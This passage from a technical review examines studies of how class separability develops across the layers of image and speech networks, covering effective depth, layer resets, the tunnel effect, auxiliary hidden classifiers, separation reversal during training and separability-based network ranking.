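On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with eight or more hidden layers classified nearly all training images correctly in this way from the eighth layer onwards, however many layers followed. The effective depth also hardly changed with total depth on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with results averaged over five sets of starting weights. Adding layers to an already deep network barely changed test error either. On MNIST it was 0.75 per cent with ten layers and 0.74 per cent with 15, and on CIFAR-10 it was 26.6 per cent with 16 layers and 26.5 per cent with 20. These figures don't show whether a network cut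 down to its effective depth would do equally well.

The effective depth also depends on how clean the labels are. Galanti and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the training labels with random ones in a ten-layer network for MNIST, and the effective depth at ε = 1 per cent rose from five to ten. About 1.8 per cent of the labels were then wrong, because a random label is right one time in ten. A layer that grouped the digits perfectly by their true class would therefore have an error of about 1.8 per cent against the training labels, which is above the 1 per cent limit. The new effective depth shows where the network had memorised the wrong labels, and the digits may have been separate much earlier.

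### Resetting and removing layers

In the small MNIST network of *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, only the first layer was sensitive to being reset to its starting weights. When Zhang and colleagues gave any layer new random weights instead, accuracy fell to chance. The later layers' starting weights were just as random, but the rest of the network had adapted to them during training. So a layer can be essential to a trained network even if training that layer's own weights did not improve accuracy.

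In VGG networks for CIFAR-10, the early layers were again sensitive to a reset and the late ones were not. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread over the whole depth.

These tests change one layer at a time, which exaggerates how much of a network is redundant. Suppose two layers each cut the fuzziness to a tenth, from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, and the classifier works well at 0.1 or below. Undoing either layer does no harm, but undoing both ruins the classifier. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that they could reset some layers one by one but generally not together, although they could reset about half of those layers at once if the reset layers alternated with trained ones.

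They also trained residual networks in which most blocks kept their random starting weights, and others without those blocks. The table gives the percentage error on test images. The errors are fairly high because the networks had no batch normalisation.

| Dataset and network | Full network | One block reset, average | Trained with the blocks frozen | Trained without the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
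| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

The last column is the same for both depths because only the first block of each stage remains, which leaves the same small network. ResNet-152 loses 46 of its 50 blocks. Its accuracy falls by only 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by 9.8 on ImageNet, where resetting a single block lowers it by just 0.7 on average. Whether a layer is redundant depends on the task, and resetting blocks one by one would not have shown this.

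Larger networks seem to have more layers that tolerate new random weights. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) repeated the experiment on speech-recognition models and found this pattern. Early in training, these layers were scattered through the model, and a clear division between sensitive and insensitive layers appeared only later.

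### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) split a trained image network at the first layer where a linear probe exceeds 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. They call the part before the split the extractor and the part after it the tunnel.

| Network | Dataset | Layer where the probe passes 95% of final accuracy | Layer where it passes 98% |
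|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the depth rules. In a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a probe gets close to the final accuracy at layer 4 or 5. In Schilling and colleagues' networks for the same dataset, the GDV had not begun its rapid fall by that depth, and their rule would add another five layers. The two groups trained different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the GDV's fall on CIFAR-10 happens after the classes are about as linearly separable as they will get.

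The 95 per cent threshold is generous, however. If a network's final accuracy is 92 per cent, the tunnel starts once a probe reaches 87.4 per cent. The layers in the tunnel could still reduce the error from 12.6 to 8 per cent, removing more than a third of the remaining mistakes. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold to 98 per cent moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers.

In the tunnel of VGG-19, images of the same class move closer together and the class centres move apart. The representations end up varying in only about as many directions as there are classes. Distance-based measures should therefore keep improving through the tunnel while the probe's accuracy stays nearly level.

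This compression hurts performance on new classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted probes to tell apart ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there to the output. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on new classes began to fall at an earlier layer. The late layers had discarded information that was needed to separate the new classes but not the training classes.

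Masarczyk and colleagues tested the roles of the extractor and the tunnel more directly with a swapping experiment. They trained a VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, saved both parts after each task, and combined the saved parts.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.0% | 56.8% |
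| First task | Second task | 92.5% | 58.0% |
| Second task | Second task | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Second task | First task | 50.7% | 93.7% |

Swapping the tunnel changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while swapping the extractor changed it by 36 to 42 points. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that the tunnel compresses representations in the same way whatever the task. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the second tunnel was a further-trained copy of the first, and tunnel layers change little during training. Swapping tunnels from separate training runs would be a harder test. The result also depended on the tasks having the same number of classes, since a tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on a task with more.

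The network forgot much of the first task when it learned the second, and the tunnel made this harder to repair. A new classifier for the first task reached 56.1 per cent accuracy when fitted to the output of the tunnel, and 74.4 per cent when fitted to the output of the extractor.

Accuracy fell considerably when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel to its starting weights, even though the tunnel adds little on familiar images. The final classifier had been fitted to the trained tunnel's output, and a reset changes that output even if the classes are still separable in it. Retraining avoids this problem. When the researchers trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch on the same five-class tasks, accuracy stayed close to the original network's unless the shorter version had fewer layers than the original's extractor. The shorter networks also forgot less of the first task.

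This is the most direct test of a depth rule in these experiments, because one network's curve correctly predicted how short another could be. Support for the rule in other networks is only indirect. In fully connected networks, the tunnel started at layer 4 whatever the total depth, and in VGG-16 and VGG-19 it started at layer 7. But on CIFAR-10 it started at layer 13 in ResNet-18 and layer 20 in ResNet-34, so a deep residual network's curve would overestimate how many layers a shorter one needs.

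### Training hidden layers to separate the classes

The linear classifiers that Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete add to the hidden layers in *Hidden Classification Layers* change what the layers learn instead of removing them. If CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, the network minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{output}}+\sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathrm{CE}_j$$

where CE<sub>*j*</sub> is the penalty for the classifier at layer *j*, and λ<sub>*j*</sub> sets how much it counts. With every λ<sub>*j*</sub> at zero, this is ordinary training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with the added classifiers. The Hinton network has three convolutional layers, and augmentation means training on randomly shifted and mirrored images.

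| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 99.0 → 99.2 | 90.6 → 90.8 | 66.2 → 71.5 | 34.9 → 38.4 |
| Hinton network | 98.7 → 99.4 | 92.1 → 92.6 | 81.2 → 83.3 | 52.5 → 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | – | 92.3 → 93.3 | 86.3 → 89.0 | 60.1 → 63.6 |
| ResNet-18 with augmentation | – | – | 94.4 → 94.6 | 74.7 → 75.4 |

Accuracy rose in all 13 comparisons, and the GDV improved in almost all cases. The gain of 5.3 points for LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be explained by which 10,000 images were in the test set. The gains of 0.2 points could easily be chance, especially because *Hidden Classification Layers* reports one accuracy per setting and no spread over random seeds. The search for good values of λ also meant that the modified networks had more chances to reach a high accuracy than the ordinary ones.

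It is less clear that better separation caused the gains. The added classifiers send corrections straight to the early layers, which may simply make these layers easier to train. The GDV curves of the modified networks also look much like those of the ordinary ones, with little change in the early layers and a sharp fall in the last few. The fall was steeper with the added classifiers, so most of the extra separation appeared late, although the classifiers acted on the early layers too. Augmentation shrank the gain for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 2.7 to 0.2 points, which suggests that the added classifiers, like augmentation, work partly by preventing overfitting. A useful control would attach classifiers that predict something other than the class, such as how far the image has been rotated. The early layers would then receive direct corrections that don't train them to separate the classes.

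### When separation reverses during training

Greater class separation does not always come with fewer errors. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) followed one hidden layer during training, mainly in a two-layer network with 20 hidden units that learned to sort 8,192 MNIST images into two classes. They scaled every representation to length one, then measured the radius of each class and the distance between the class centres.

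For the first 12 to 15 epochs, the classes shrank and moved apart. Then they slowly expanded and moved closer again, without returning to where they had started. Training error fell throughout. The same reversal appeared on Fashion-MNIST, on KMNIST (a set of handwritten Japanese characters), and in an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10. It disappeared when the labels were random.

Ciceri and colleagues traced the reversal to the images that the network still misclassified when the reversal began. They found about 800 of these "stragglers", which were largely the same images whatever the starting weights. When the network trained without them, the classes separated steadily and never reversed. Removing the same number of random images did not have this effect.

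Fixing a few mistakes can reduce separation, as a small example shows. Class A has 90 points at 1 on a line and ten at −0.1, class B is its mirror image, and the boundary between the classes is at zero. Ten per cent of the points are on the wrong side, the class centres are 1.78 apart, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.33. If the network can move the ten misclassified points in each class to the correct side, at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, only by also pulling 45 of the others in to a distance of 0.2, it removes every mistake. However, the centres are then only 1.10 apart and the standard deviation rises to 0.41. Averages over whole classes get worse because 45 points in each class lose margin while only ten are corrected.

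Test error rose much more when Ciceri and colleagues left the stragglers out of training than when they left out a random set of the same size. When they added a lot of noise to the test images, however, leaving out the stragglers lowered the error. The first result shows that the stragglers are informative examples, but not that the reversal itself improves generalisation. One could test that by keeping the stragglers in the training set and penalising expansion of the classes.

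The results are compatible with those of *Hidden Classification Layers*. The classifiers added in that paper train a hidden layer to put each image, including outliers, on the right side of a boundary. They don't directly train it to shrink class radii or move class centres further apart.

### Predicting accuracy from separability

A separability score could be useful even if it has no causal role, for example to choose between networks without training each one. Kalhor, Kalhor and Rahmani (2020), in *Ranking and Rejecting of Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks in Transfer Learning*, propose using it to choose among ImageNet-trained networks for reuse on another dataset. They pass the new images through each network and compute the separation index (1 − N3) at the last feature layer. They rank the networks from highest index to lowest and reject any that score below the raw images.

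The largest test used Linnaeus 5, which has 8,000 photographs in five classes of equal size. The raw images had a separation index of 0.335. Accuracy was measured on held-out images after training a new classifier on each network's features.

| Network | Separation index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.94 | 97.2% |
| Inception v3 | 0.92 | 96.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.87 | 96.2% |
| VGG16 | 0.69 | 85.3% |
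| VGG19 | 0.68 | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 42.3% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.32 | 18.6% |

The two rankings match exactly, and they also match for three networks on images of breast tumours. On lung scans of people with and without COVID-19, two of seven networks swap places.

The lowest accuracies in the table look suspicious, though. EfficientNetB3 did no better than guessing, which would get 20 per cent right, and 42.3 per cent is very low for ResNet-50 on easy photographs. The cause is probably faulty input, because these networks need pixel values on different scales and the procedure as described adjusts only image size and the number of colour channels. If the input was faulty, the index correctly detected a problem, but the wide range of accuracies made the networks easier to rank than if they had all worked properly. The 0.3-point gap between the top two networks, Xception and Inception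 v3, is within the sampling error for 1,600 held-out images.

The rule for rejecting networks is also unreliable. ResNet-50 fell below the threshold on the tumour images, yet classified 79.4 per cent of them correctly in a two-class task. N3 also depends on the number of images. With half the tumour images, the index of the best network, VGG16, fell from 0.719 to 0.677, which is below the 0.682 for the full set of raw images. Anyone who compared the networks' values from half the images with the raw-image value from the full set would therefore reject all three networks.

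Galanti and colleagues use effective depth to derive an upper limit on test error. A network trained on one half of the data also fits its own predictions for the other half, mistakes included. If fitting a given number of wrong labels normally takes a deeper network than this one, it has probably made fewer mistakes than that. Under further assumptions, such as evenly distributed mistakes, the limit was 10 per cent for an MNIST network with an actual error of 0.75 per cent, and 66 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network with an error of 27 per cent. This improves on older limits based on the size of the weights, which came out far above 100 per cent, but it is too loose for choosing between good networks.

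Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, studied sudden changes in separability during training. The paper measures separability as the share of the total spread that lies between classes, or 1/(1 + *C*), where *C* is the trace ratio. Jithendrakumar computed this share every five epochs at four places in each network, and counted a jump whenever any of the four values had changed by more than 5 per cent of its starting value. The networks were ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the dataset in question.

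| Test images | Runs | Correlation between jumps and accuracy | The same, comparing only runs of the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur or frost | 15 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

More jumps were associated with lower accuracy, strongly on the first two datasets, but none of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 0.7 jumps and 85.5 per cent accuracy, while ResNet-101 averaged 8.7 jumps and 74.0 per cent. The number of jumps mostly reflects which network is being trained, and on CIFAR-10 the number of layers alone predicts accuracy better than the number of jumps does, with a correlation of −0.93.

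Jithendrakumar also reports a significant correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100 after controlling for depth as a numeric variable. This control assumes each extra layer has the same effect. But ResNet-18 averaged only 0.8 jumps on CIFAR-100, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both averaged 7.8, so much of the difference between the networks remains after a linear adjustment for depth.

The counting method may also favour some networks, because a layer that starts at a separability of 0.02 needs a change of only 0.001 to count as a jump, while one that starts at 0.2 needs 0.01. The deeper networks happened to be less accurate in these experiments, but Zhang and colleagues' deeper residual networks were more accurate on ImageNet. If deeper networks also had more jumps there, the correlation would change sign.
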